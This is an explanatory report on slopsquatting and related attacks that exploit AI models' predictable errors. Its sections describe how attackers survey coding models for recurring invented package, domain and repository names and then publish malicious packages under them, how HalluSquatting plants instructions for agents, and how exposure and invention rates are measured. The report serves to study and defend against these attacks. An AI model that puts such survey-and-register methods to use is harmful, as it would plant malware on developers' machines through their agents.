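# Attacks that exploit an AI model's own predictable errors by altering its surroundings

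## What it means to attack a model through its surroundings

An environment-shaping attack changes what an AI model will encounter, so that an error the model already tends to make serves the attacker. The attacker does not break into the model, retrain it or write to it. In the best-documented example, AI models that write code sometimes recommend software that does not exist. A person who notices which names keep coming up can publish something harmful under one of them and wait for it to be installed. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a car navigation system that occasionally directs drivers to an empty field. The wrong directions are only a nuisance unless someone learns where they lead and waits there for the drivers.

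A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of training text. An agent is a language model that uses tools to browse the web, run commands on a computer or install software, often with nobody reading each step. An agent may act on its own mistake within seconds, while a wrong answer in a chat window does no harm until a person acts on it.

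Much of what coding agents do involves packages, which are reusable code that programmers install by name instead of writing it themselves. Packages are stored in public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The command "pip install" or "npm install", followed by a name, downloads whatever the registry holds under that name and may run some of it immediately. Spracklen and colleagues point out that people can upload to these registries anonymously and without rigorous oversight, and that attackers have used them to plant malware for years.

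Andrew Nesbitt, the creator of the open-source data service Ecosyste.ms, explains that a model writing an install command from memory predicts a likely string of characters, which may or may not be the name of a real package. The model doesn't check the registry. Researchers usually call the failures "hallucinated" packages. This report uses the plainer, broader term "invented name" for any package, repository, skill or domain name that a model produces when nothing legitimate has that name. (An agent skill is a file of written instructions that an agent loads to carry out a type of task.) People and agents act on invented names because they tend to sound right.

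### Three conditions

Security writers have named several attacks of this kind, but the whole class has no settled name. Three conditions distinguish it from related attacks: the attacker gives the model no instruction, the error comes from the model's own tendencies, and the attacker can predict the error well enough to prepare for it.

The definition excludes text from the attacker that tells the model what to do. Other instructions may still be present, such as the user's request or commands in a manual that the agent consults.

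It can be hard to tell from the output whether an error is the model's own. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes attacks in which the attacker inserts text into a rule file to steer a coding agent away from a genuine package and towards the attacker's. A rule file contains standing instructions that the agent reads along with the user's request. A user who saw only the finished program might think the model had invented the wrong package name, but the attacker caused the error, so these attacks fall outside the class despite the word "hallucination" in the paper's title.

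A model that made up a new package name every time would be unreliable but hard to exploit, because an attacker couldn't know which name to claim. But when Spracklen and colleagues put the same question to a model repeatedly, about 45 percent of the nonexistent packages came back every time. An attacker can find these recurring names by watching the model's output, without understanding why the model favours them.

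The definition covers more than packages. A web page can meet it if its author relies on a model's tendency to repeat whatever a search returns. An odd move in a board game can also meet it if a program reliably misjudges that move.

### A schematic case

Suppose several popular models tend to recommend a package called "sheet!mender" when users want to repair damaged spreadsheets. (The name is safe to print because neither PyPI nor npm accepts new names with an exclamation mark.) At first this wastes a little time. The agent runs the install command, finds that the registry has no such package, and tries something else.

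An attacker who has been asking models ordinary programming questions notices that they keep recommending the same nonexistent package. The attacker publishes a package under that name, which repairs spreadsheets imperfectly and also copies any passwords it finds on the machine. Some weeks later, an accountant who has never had any contact with the attacker asks an agent to repair a file. The model produces the same name, and the install command now succeeds because the package exists.

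The model received the same kind of request and gave the same answer on both occasions, and nothing it had read before it chose the package contained hostile text. Only the registry had changed, and that change also removed the registry's error message, the one signal that would have exposed the mistake. Spracklen and colleagues raise this point against the common suggestion that software should check each recommended name against the registry's list, because a name passes that check once an attacker has registered it.

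### Where prompt injection begins

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions that the user did not give into outside content that a model will read. A typical case is a web page with a hidden line that tells any visiting agent to send its user's files elsewhere. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term.

Prompt injection and attacks on a model's surroundings can look alike, since both reach the model through material it finds for itself. Prompt injection, however, needs somebody to plant malicious instructions. Alon Hertz helped test how agents handle companies' llms.txt files (text files that websites publish as guidance for AI agents). In the cases he studied, "the instruction itself can be completely benign and come from a legitimate source", according to an interview that a reader quotes beneath Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code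 on Corporate Networks* (2026). The danger comes later, when someone else claims the package or domain that the instruction points to. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* lists ways that genuine documentation can end up pointing to a package that isn't there. For instance, the writer may have mistyped the package's name, or the company may have moved the package or never published it.

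Hertz's cases are borderline under the definition. They fit in that the attacker gives no instruction and anyone can find the dangling reference in advance. But the wrong name comes from the company's documentation, and the model's only part in the error is its tendency to treat such documentation as true. That tendency is enough for the cases to count, though they are less clear examples than cases where the model makes up the name unaided.

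Willison first filed an attack on a coding agent under prompt injection, then added a correction on August 30, 2026, after a reader pointed out that the model never followed any malicious instruction from the website involved. Willison agreed and called it "more of a confused environment attack", in which the nature of the agent's surroundings produces the exploit.

The distinction between prompt injection and an attack through a model's surroundings matters to defenders in practice. A filter that searches incoming text for suspicious orders may catch prompt injection, but with "sheet!mender" it has nothing to search for until the package is already being downloaded. The distinction can still be seen as thin, since the article that carried Hertz's interview traces both problems to the fact that an agent with permission to run commands may treat anything it processes as an instruction.

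### Mixed cases

Some attacks combine environment shaping with prompt injection. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting. The attacker registers a repository or skill under a name that models tend to invent, then fills it with instructions for any agent that fetches it. This is purely an environment-shaping attack until the fetch, and it becomes prompt injection once the agent reads the contents.

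Spira and colleagues classify their attack as "promptware", meaning inputs that work like malware by exploiting the model inside an application. They distinguish it from package attacks because those harm the software a model helps to write, while theirs takes over the agent as it works. This distinction was clearer when models only suggested code, but an agent that installs packages itself can run the attacker's program on the user's machine during the same task, without any injected instructions.

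Companies' replies to Spira and colleagues show that these attacks do not fit neatly into existing categories. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, treated the report as prompt injection, which is excluded from its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws). Anthropic treated it as hallucination in other firms' products and also cited an exclusion for dependency hijacking. GitHub, which hosts code repositories, answered that creating a repository under an available name is expected behaviour.

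Training-data poisoning is also close to this class of attacks. The attacker publishes material, hoping that a developer will train a future model on it. If that works, the attacker has changed the model itself, giving it an error it would not otherwise have made. A single web page can serve both purposes, because an agent may find it in its surroundings during a search and a developer may add it to the next model's training set. Someone who sees a model repeat the page's claims may be unable to tell whether the model found the page during a search or was trained on it.

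### Older relatives

Attackers exploited predictable errors long before language models existed. Typosquatting, which began with web addresses and spread to package registries, means registering a name close to a real one to catch human typing errors. Bitsquatting, which a security researcher demonstrated in 2011, exploits computer memory errors instead. The squatter registers a domain one bit different from a popular one and receives the requests that those errors misdirect. Spira and colleagues contrast typosquatting, which exploits human errors, with their own attack, which exploits the errors of models. The two also differ in how the attacker finds a name. A typosquatter starts from a real name and works out the likely typos, whereas a name invented by a model need not resemble any existing name.

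Dependency confusion, which the security researcher Alex Birsan made public in February 2021, exploits the rule an installer uses to choose between packages with the same name. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry and refer to them only by name, as Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains. An attacker publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on the public registry. Depending on its settings, the company's installer may check both registries and take the higher version, which is the attacker's. Willison (2021) pointed to an option in Python's installer that did this, and reported that Birsan earned over $130,000 in bug bounties. Nesbitt counts more than 35 major companies affected, including Apple and Microsoft.

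Birsan had to hunt for internal names in leaked files and error messages, company by company. Nesbitt suggests that language models could unintentionally reveal some of these names. If leaked company code was in a model's training data, a name that looks invented to an outsider may be a real internal name somewhere, and the model may recommend it to the developers whose systems are exposed. Nesbitt calls the combination speculative and knows of no documented case.

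The closest precedent involves Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Outside developers can publish voice apps for it, called "skills", and a user opens one by saying its name. Until April 2017, users had to enable a skill in their account first. Once Amazon dropped that requirement, a misheard name could open a stranger's app.

Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, first measured how Alexa misheard words. They sent it 11,460 recordings of 60 American speakers saying single words from a list of 188, and repeated each recording 50 times. Alexa transcribed 68.9 percent of them correctly. Many of the errors were too varied to be useful to an attacker. Alexa never transcribed "unadvised" correctly, for example, but it produced 147 different wrong versions. It never transcribed "boil" correctly either, but 94.3 percent of those errors were "Boyle".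 Kumar and colleagues found 24 words like "boil", which Alexa misheard more than half the time, with a single wrong transcription accounting for more than half of the errors. Eight of these words were mistaken for homophones, and ten more for words that differed by a single speech sound.

The team then built test skills under the misheard names. For 91.7 percent of the words that Alexa systematically misheard, it opened the test skill instead of the intended one at least once. A variant exploited errors specific to speakers of one region or gender, and succeeded in 72.7 percent of the regional cases and 83.3 percent of the gender cases. "At least once" is a low bar, and Kumar and colleagues worked only in a developer environment and published no malicious skill. Their results show that the attack was possible but don't measure how many users it would have affected.

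They also distinguished their attack from earlier ones on voice assistants, which injected commands through specially crafted audio. Theirs relied on errors intrinsic to the speech-recognition system, and the attacker only had to register a public skill. Willison's reader insisted on the same distinction eight years later.

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that models tend to invent. The word dates from April 2025 and combines "slop", slang for careless AI output, with "squatting". By Nesbitt's account, it came out of a conversation with Seth Larson, a developer in residence at the Python Software Foundation, about how a registry's log of failed requests could reveal which nonexistent packages developers were trying to install. Nesbitt remarked that the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested one, and Nesbitt posted it on Mastodon. Gooding (2025) reported the term on April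 8 with credit to both, and four days later Willison quoted Nesbitt's post, which describes slopsquatting as "the AI brother of typosquatting". Nesbitt credits Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security with documenting the attack in 2023, before the word existed.

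## What the attacker must know, control and wait for

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) takes its threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do) from Spracklen and colleagues. Under these assumptions, a slopsquatter only needs to be able to register packages on PyPI and npm, which anyone with an email address can do. The attacker has no access to the company behind the AI model, does not train the AI model further, and has no special access to the registries or to anyone's computer.

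Churilov divides the attack into six steps. The attacker carries out only the first two, finding the invented names and publishing malicious packages under them. The other four depend on a developer whom the attacker never contacts. Uploading is free, so the attacker pays only for model queries. Churilov estimates that a survey with the same scope as the paper's, which collected almost 200,000 answers from five models, would cost about $1,160.

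*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) makes nearly the same assumptions. Its attacker is an ordinary user of the models who cannot plant training data, insert prompts into other people's applications or alter a reply before it reaches the victim. The attacker can ask questions, record the answers, check public sources to see which names exist, and register accounts, packages and domains.

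Li and Gao apply this to more than packages. Models also invent web domains, GitHub accounts and plugins for continuous integration (services that build and test software automatically). Sometimes they name a real plugin but invent the version number. Models just as predictably recommend resources that the owners have since deleted or moved, because their training data is old. An attacker may be able to take over the abandoned names.

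Li and Gao's boldest assumption is that the victims are developers with little security knowledge who put generated code into their software without checking it. Many developers do work that way, but an attacker can't choose who will be careless or when, so slopsquatting is a poor way to attack a particular company by a set date. The attacker registers a package under the invented name and waits, and the attack may fail if the registry removes the package or users move to a model that doesn't invent that name.

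Defenders also have some time between when a model starts inventing a name and when an attacker claims it. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports identifying invented domains 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them.

### How this differs from adversarial examples

Most theoretical work on fooling AI models concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. In the standard version, the attacker starts with an input *x*, such as a photograph, that the model labels correctly as *y*. The attacker then looks for a small change δ that makes the model as wrong as possible:

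maximise L(*x* + δ, *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ε limits the size of the change, usually so that a person won't notice it.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers would have to obey that limit. They sorted attackers into five "action spaces" by what they may present to the model. The tightest allows only changes that nobody could detect, and they found no compelling real case that required it. A looser one allows any change that preserves the content. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture heavily, because viewers will put up with it. Other attackers may build an input from scratch if it looks normal to people, such as a disguise that must get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard.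 Spammers and malware authors may also start from scratch, but their input must still deliver an advertisement or a working program. The last group, which includes thieves trying to unlock stolen phones that recognise their owners' faces, has none of these limits.

Slopsquatting doesn't fit on this scale because all five action spaces describe inputs to the model, and a slopsquatter gives the victim's model no input. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) also defines the attacker's action space as the kinds of input the attacker can present to the defender's model. Suppose the model *f* turns a request *x* into a package name *f*(*x*), and the registry *R* returns whatever it holds under that name, *R*(*f*(*x*)). An adversarial example changes *x*, whereas slopsquatting changes what *R* returns for one name and leaves *x* and *f* unchanged.

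Making a model robust to small changes in its input does nothing to stop slopsquatting, and could help the attacker. A model that gives the same answer however the user words the question will also repeat the same invented name.

Gilmer and colleagues discuss one attack that comes close. Researchers often justify work on adversarial examples with a stop sign that an attacker has subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. The car's designers have to handle missing signs anyway, since wind blows them down. The program that recognises signs is correct when it reports none standing. The car fails later, if it treats the absence of a sign as permission to drive on. Gilmer and colleagues take the existence of an easier attack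 that needs no labelling error as a warning that the adversarial-example game may miss something important about a system's security.

Gilmer and colleagues also ask who moves first. The defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit to a method without reference to the defender's model, because the defender can collect samples of the attack and train against them. In slopsquatting, the developer moves first by releasing a model. The attacker studies the model by querying it but cannot inspect it, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "blackbox" setting. But the attacker must then commit too, by publishing a package in a registry where anyone can examine it. After that, each side can respond to the other's last move.

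### Exposure as a product

An invented name does harm only if several things happen together. For a single name *i* over a given period, the expected number of harmful installations is

exposure = *N* × *p* × *h* × *a*

where *N* is the number of requests that people and agents make, *p* is the chance that a request leads the model to produce the name *i*, *h* is the chance that a hostile party holds that name at the time, and *a* is the chance that someone or something then acts on it. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If any factor is zero, so is the exposure, however large the others are. Adding up the results for every invented name gives the total. The formula works equally well for domains or repositories, with "visits" or "fetches" in place of installations.

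Studies usually report an average error rate, which is the sum of *p* over all invented names. An attacker can hold only some of those names, so what matters is how much of the error falls on them. Imagine a model that invents a package in 5 percent of its answers, spread evenly over 10,000 names. An attacker who registers ten of the names will match one answer in 20,000. A second model invents packages in only 1 percent of its answers, but half of those inventions fall on ten names. Registering those ten matches one answer in 200. The second model makes a fifth as many errors and is a hundred times more useful to the attacker. (Both models are imaginary.)

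The package names that models actually invent also vary in how many models share them. Churilov reports that Spracklen and colleagues found 81 percent of distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the models they tested. In Churilov's own test, however, all five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' products. Whether an outsider can register a given name also depends on the registry's rules.

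The average error rate still sets a ceiling on exposure, because an attacker can't exploit more errors than a model makes. But it is a poor guide to how far below that ceiling the real exposure lies. A developer could halve the rate by eliminating thousands of made-up names that the model rarely produces, without affecting the ten that an attacker would most want to use.

Multiplying the average of *p* by the average of *h* can also mislead. Attackers have good reason to register the names that models produce most often, so *h* is likely to be highest where *p* is highest, and the product of the averages would then understate the danger. It could overstate the danger if registries block the most common invented names first. An estimate therefore has to multiply *p* by *h* for each name before adding the results.

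Agents mainly affect *a*. A chatbot's user may look a package up before installing it, or notice that it appeared last week and has no documentation. When an agent installs software itself, the attacker no longer needs Li and Gao's careless developer, because even a careful one may never see the name. Agents probably also raise *N*, because an agent whose first installation fails may guess another name within the same task. But an agent that must ask before installing anything, or that can install only from an approved list, may have a lower *a* than a hurried person.

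### Where public taxonomies put these attacks

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, comes closest to describing slopsquatting in full. Its July 2026 release splits the attack into two entries. In "Discover LLM Hallucinations", attackers question models and pick out things in the answers that have no real-world source. In "Publish Hallucinated Entities", they create a real counterpart that they control. Both entries cover software packages, commands, web addresses, company names and email addresses. According to the discovery entry, different models produce the same hallucinations, so a name found with one model may also work against another's users.

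MITRE rates both techniques "Demonstrated", while some neighbouring entries are rated "Realized". PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS data, links the publishing technique to a single case, a researchers' exercise from June 2024. If Unit 42 is right that attackers already register invented domains, the rating is out of date. *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, the matching page in MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, lists no artifacts for the technique (files, connections or other parts of a system that a defender could watch).

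ATLAS has no single entry for attacks through a model's surroundings, so related techniques are spread across several entries. "Masquerading" includes taking over a trusted name after its owner deletes or renames it. "Retrieval Content Crafting" covers content that attackers write for a model to retrieve, with or without injected instructions. "AI Agent Clickbait" covers web pages that bait agents into clicking or copying things, using misleading buttons or prompt-like text. Counting incidents under the last two entries would mix prompt injection with attacks that contain no instructions.

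*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a larger gap. It describes its field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, which fits slopsquatting well. But its index of attacks has no entry for invented names, and its only supply-chain attack on generative AI is model poisoning. It also excludes flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy". Slopsquatting begins with that kind of inaccuracy, which an attacker then exploits without changing the model.

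HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' information security, instead classifies the threat as a kind of inaccuracy. Its draft AI security requirements list "hallucinated package squatting" under confabulation, meaning false output that a model presents as fact. This at least puts the threat on a checklist, but a company might give the requirements under that heading to the people responsible for answer quality and never show them to its security team.

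Google DeepMind researchers published the broadest scheme in March 2026. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, define a trap as content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. They sort traps by the part of the agent's operation that each one targets. Their six categories cut across the line between prompt injection and environment-shaping attacks:

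| Category | Target | How it works | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands hidden in page code, images or formatting | Prompt injection |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted wording, misleading framing, stories about a model | Mostly environment shaping |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False entries in documents or memory, corrupted examples | Mixed |
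| Behavioural control | Action | Explicit commands | Prompt injection |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | Signals that many agents react to in related ways | Mostly environment shaping |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human supervisor | Agent output that exploits human biases | Mostly prompt injection |

Slanted wording is a clear case of environment shaping. A page that keeps calling a product "the industry-standard solution" gives no command, and its author relies on models' tendency to repeat such language in their summaries. But Franklin and colleagues group slanted wording with traps that disguise malicious instructions as a security exercise, which are prompt injection. Stories about a model's personality, like other planted pages, can work as environment shaping or as training-data poisoning.

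The cognitive-state category is the hardest to divide. Planting a false statement where an agent will look it up counts as environment shaping, because the attacker relies on the agent treating retrieved text as fact. Corrupting the worked examples or rewards an agent learns from during a task does not, because the attacker creates the error. Planting harmless-looking entries in an agent's memory that mislead it only in a particular later situation could be classed either way.

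Systemic traps exploit errors that many agents share. A fabricated headline could make trading agents built on similar models all sell at once. In an older case that Franklin and colleagues cite, attackers fed navigation apps traffic data from nonexistent drivers and sent real drivers into a single bottleneck. One type of systemic trap is prompt injection, because it splits a malicious prompt into harmless-looking fragments that several agents reassemble. Human-in-the-loop traps exploit a predictable error by the human supervisor, such as approving a technical summary without understanding it. In Franklin and colleagues' examples, the attacker generally reaches the supervisor through an agent already commandeered by prompt injection.

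Franklin and colleagues don't discuss invented names. Their definition starts from content an agent encounters, whereas a slopsquatter exploits a name the model invents before it encounters anything. They also want policymakers to separate active traps from "passive adversarial examples", meaning content that agents misunderstand because of their own limitations. Slopsquatting would be hard to classify, since it is a deliberate attack on such a limitation.

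The categories also differ in how much evidence supports them. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. But the paper calls systemic and human-in-the-loop traps a more theoretical threat, and describes the trap that splits up a prompt as "currently more hypothetical".

### Why attackers fake the signals that others trust

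Under Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways this happens, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. A measure may match the goal only imperfectly, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. It may stop matching the goal at extreme values. It may accompany the goal without causing it, so changing the measure does not advance the goal. In the fourth case, adversarial Goodhart, other people game the measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant subdivided this case by how the regulator and the agent behave.

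Gilmer and colleagues treat adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, and slopsquatting closely fits the law's adversarial version. A package's presence in a registry was once decent evidence that somebody had written useful software under that name. It never proved that the package was safe, but few people had a reason to publish under a name nobody would type. Now that models produce such names, an attacker gains by publishing packages under them, and the evidence becomes weaker because people rely on it. Planted web pages exploit the same weakness if an agent treats agreement among several pages as a sign of truth, because one person can write them all.

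A check may therefore perform well in testing on packages published before anyone was trying to defeat it, then do worse once many agents use it and attackers learn what it looks for. Adversarial Goodhart implies that performance will fall, but not by how much, which depends partly on how hard the signal is to fake. Gilmer and colleagues observe that even a faulty malware detector can be useful if it examines features that are hard for the attacker to alter. Registering a package name is easy. It is much harder to fake a package with ten years of releases and other established software that depends on it, although an attacker might still take over such a package by stealing its maintainer's password.

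## Laboratory measurements of the names that models invent

A laboratory can measure only one of the four factors that make up exposure, *p*, which is the chance that a request leads a model to produce a particular invented name. Researchers send a model thousands of programming requests, extract the package names from its answers and look each one up in the registry. The last two steps are difficult, and much of the disagreement between published rates comes from how each team handled them.

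### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the baseline measurements in *We Have a Package for You!*, which appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Three of the models were commercial ones from OpenAI, and the other 13 were open models, which anyone can download and run. About half the requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help. Another model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

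The packages a program needs can't always be identified from its code, because the code imports modules, which are units of code inside a package, and a module's name can differ from the package's. Python programmers install Pillow, for example, but their code imports PIL. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected package names in three ways. They searched each answer for install commands, which appeared in only 7 percent of the output. They showed the model its own code and asked which packages the code required. They also asked the model which packages would help with the original request. The two questions imitate a user who runs the code, gets an error about a missing package and asks the model what to install.

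The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7 percent of cases the package was missing from the registries' lists of January 2024. The missing share averaged 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent, and the lowest rate among open models was 13.63 percent. The models invented 205,474 different names.

To find out whether these errors were random, the team took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and sent each one ten more times. The original name came back in all ten reruns for 43 percent of the requests, in none for 39 percent, and in some for the remaining 18 percent. (The 45 percent quoted earlier comes from a shorter article by Spracklen and colleagues, which rounds the figure.) Of the names that came back at all, about seven in ten came back every time, so an attacker can separate the stable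 names from the random ones by asking the same question a few more times.

The test shows that many invented names are stable features of a model. However, the reruns used exactly the same wording, so they don't measure how often a model would give the same name to victims, who will ask for roughly the same thing in their own words.

### A replication on newer models

Churilov sent the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. For the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, Churilov rechecked every name and replaced all the figures in the earlier versions. For each model, this version gives the share of package mentions that are invented, which is the measure Spracklen and colleagues used, and the share of answers that contain at least one invented name.

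| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Same, Python only | Same, JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name | Refusals and answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
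| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini is the worst of the five models when the rate is calculated per mention and the best when it is calculated per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the requests. An answer without code names no packages, so it is excluded from the per-mention rate but counts as harmless in the per-answer rate. The per-answer rate is lower than the per-mention rate for every model because many answers mention no package. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, made roughly 30,000 mentions in almost 40,000 answers.

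The rate per answer is more useful for estimating exposure, since *N* is the number of requests. The rate per mention is better for comparing how reliable models are when they name a package.

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are level with the best commercial models of 2024 and that open models have caught up. The results do show that the problem persists, but the 2024 and 2026 rates aren't directly comparable. Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements in the answers, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking for a list of packages. Asking outright can raise the rate a great deal. When Li and Gao put ordinary Python questions to GPT-4o-mini, 8.36 percent of the packages it named were invented, compared with 37.09 percent when they asked it to recommend a package for the same questions. The 2024 baseline may therefore be high because of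 how the names were collected, and any improvement since then may be smaller than the difference in rates.

The second conclusion is based on only one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, a top-tier model. Most of the open models in the 2024 study were far smaller, and Churilov accepts that small models may still perform as badly as they did then.

The newer models could look better than they are for two other reasons. The requests have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, and Churilov's extraction misses install commands for tools other than pip and npm. Churilov's method also still counts some unusual module names as invented packages, which can make models look worse than they are. The study does not cover models released since April.

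In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found a higher rate of invented names in JavaScript (21.3 percent) than in Python (15.8 percent), but all five newer models had higher rates in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer names than Claude Sonnet 4.6 despite being the smaller model. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper attributed this partly to Haiku's use of extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Churilov withdrew that explanation after finding that neither model had used extended thinking. Differences in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, remain a possible cause, but Churilov could not test this.

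### Deciding that a name does not exist

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some real packages as invented because they compared names with saved package lists from 2025, which lacked any package published between the date of the list and the date of the experiment. They also counted correct import statements as mistakes whenever the module and the package had different names.

For the fourth version, Churilov queried the live registries on November 7 and 8, 2026, using two independent methods for each registry. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in both of two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the results disagreed, Churilov marked the name as unknown and left it out. For packages that existed, Churilov compared the publication date with the time of the model's answer. The model had made no mistake if the package was already there, but a name that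 somebody published later still counted as invented, because nobody held it when the model produced it.

The recheck lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions Churilov removed, 189 were the module names of real packages, 51 were names of packages that already existed, and 44 were strings the registry would never accept as a name. The rest were uncertain cases and one spelling variant.

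Other studies have probably overcounted for a related reason. Python comes with a standard library, whose modules need no installation and so don't appear on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that a simple registry lookup counts these modules as invented packages. In their tests of small models, this mistake raised the average measured rate for Python from 24.7 to 32.3 percent under ordinary settings, and by as much as 9.4 points under one of the defences. They argue that earlier evaluations made the same mistake. Churilov's did not, since none of the names in question was a standard-library module.

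Registry lookups can also miss invented names, because a name that an attacker has already registered is counted as real. Spracklen and colleagues therefore describe their rates as a lower bound.

### Names that several models share

The five models in Churilov's study produced 2,282 different invented names, and 104 of those names came from all five models. By the paper's counts, these 104 names are less than 5 percent of the total but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or about 42 percent. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because a name that all five models produce must appear at least five times, but these names appear 26 times on average.

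Outsiders cannot register some of these names. Four are npm names with a prefix that only Ember, a JavaScript project, can publish under. The security company Socket judged that the other 12 npm names could be registered. The remaining 88 names are for PyPI. Its security team reviewed an earlier, longer list and said that PyPI's rules left 41 of those names open to registration, but did not say which. Churilov has not estimated how many of the 41 are among the current 88.

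On average, two of the five models shared about 22 percent of the names that either had invented. The highest figure was 34 percent, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Li and Gao found much less overlap among four older models. The average was 0.62 percent for packages, although it rose to 6 percent between two GPT models and 11 percent between two Llama models. Newer models may make more similar mistakes, but the two studies used different requests and ways of collecting names, so the comparison is only suggestive.

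### Small local models and less common languages

Many developers run small open models on their own computers, for privacy or to save money. Djire and colleagues tested eight such models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They asked each one to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Even after the correction for standard libraries, the models had invented between 16.1 and 47.9 percent of the packages they recommended.

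Within each family, larger models invented a smaller share of their package names. The rate fell from 47.9 to 27.6 percent for Alibaba's Qwen, from 38.2 to 18.4 percent for Google's Gemma, and from 39.2 to 20.9 percent for DeepSeek's coding models. The programming language mattered about as much. The smaller Qwen model invented 63.1 percent of its Rust packages, while Mistral's model invented 7.6 percent of its JavaScript packages. All these rates come from direct requests for a list of packages, so model size isn't the only reason they might differ from Churilov's.

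*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) shows more clearly how much the request itself matters. Raj and Sahu wrote 300 Python requests by hand for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They counted a failure when a detector still found a suspicious package after the model had tried again. The model never failed on everyday data-engineering tasks but failed on 73 percent of the requests written to provoke failures, such as those asking for a package that doesn't exist. The individual percentages mean little, because the detector also flagged some genuine packages and each type of request had only 5 to 30 examples, but the gap between these two types is too wide to be due to chance.

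The results for Rust are different. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested models from six families, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, on 2,794 coding tasks. Overall, 22.23 percent of the crates (Rust's equivalent of packages) that the code referred to did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 16.18 percent, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, at 26.90 percent. The commercial models did slightly worse on average than the open ones. Model size made no measurable difference, with the rate for Qwen's coding model staying between about 19 and 22 percent from half a billion to 32 billion parameters.

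These results seem to contradict those of Djire and colleagues, who also tested Rust and found a strong effect of size in the Qwen family, but the two teams counted different things. Zheng and colleagues counted references in finished code, and in about 45 percent of their cases the code referred to an existing module as if it were a separate crate. Large models may make that mistake as often as small ones while being better at recommending packages that exist. Neither study tests this explanation.

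The 22 percent overstates the opportunity for an attacker. Rust code that refers to a crate triggers a download only if the project also lists the crate in a separate file, and many generated snippets leave out that listing.

### Domains, accounts and plugins

Invented package names have been studied the most, but models get some other kinds of names wrong more often. Li and Gao measured several of these other kinds in two GPT models and two Llama models, all older than the ones in Churilov's study. In the generated code, 1.7 to 3.4 percent of the web domains and 5.8 to 18 percent of the GitHub accounts were invented or had lapsed. In the generated configuration files for GitHub Actions, GitHub's continuous-integration service, 70 to 96 percent of the plugins could not be found, depending on the model.

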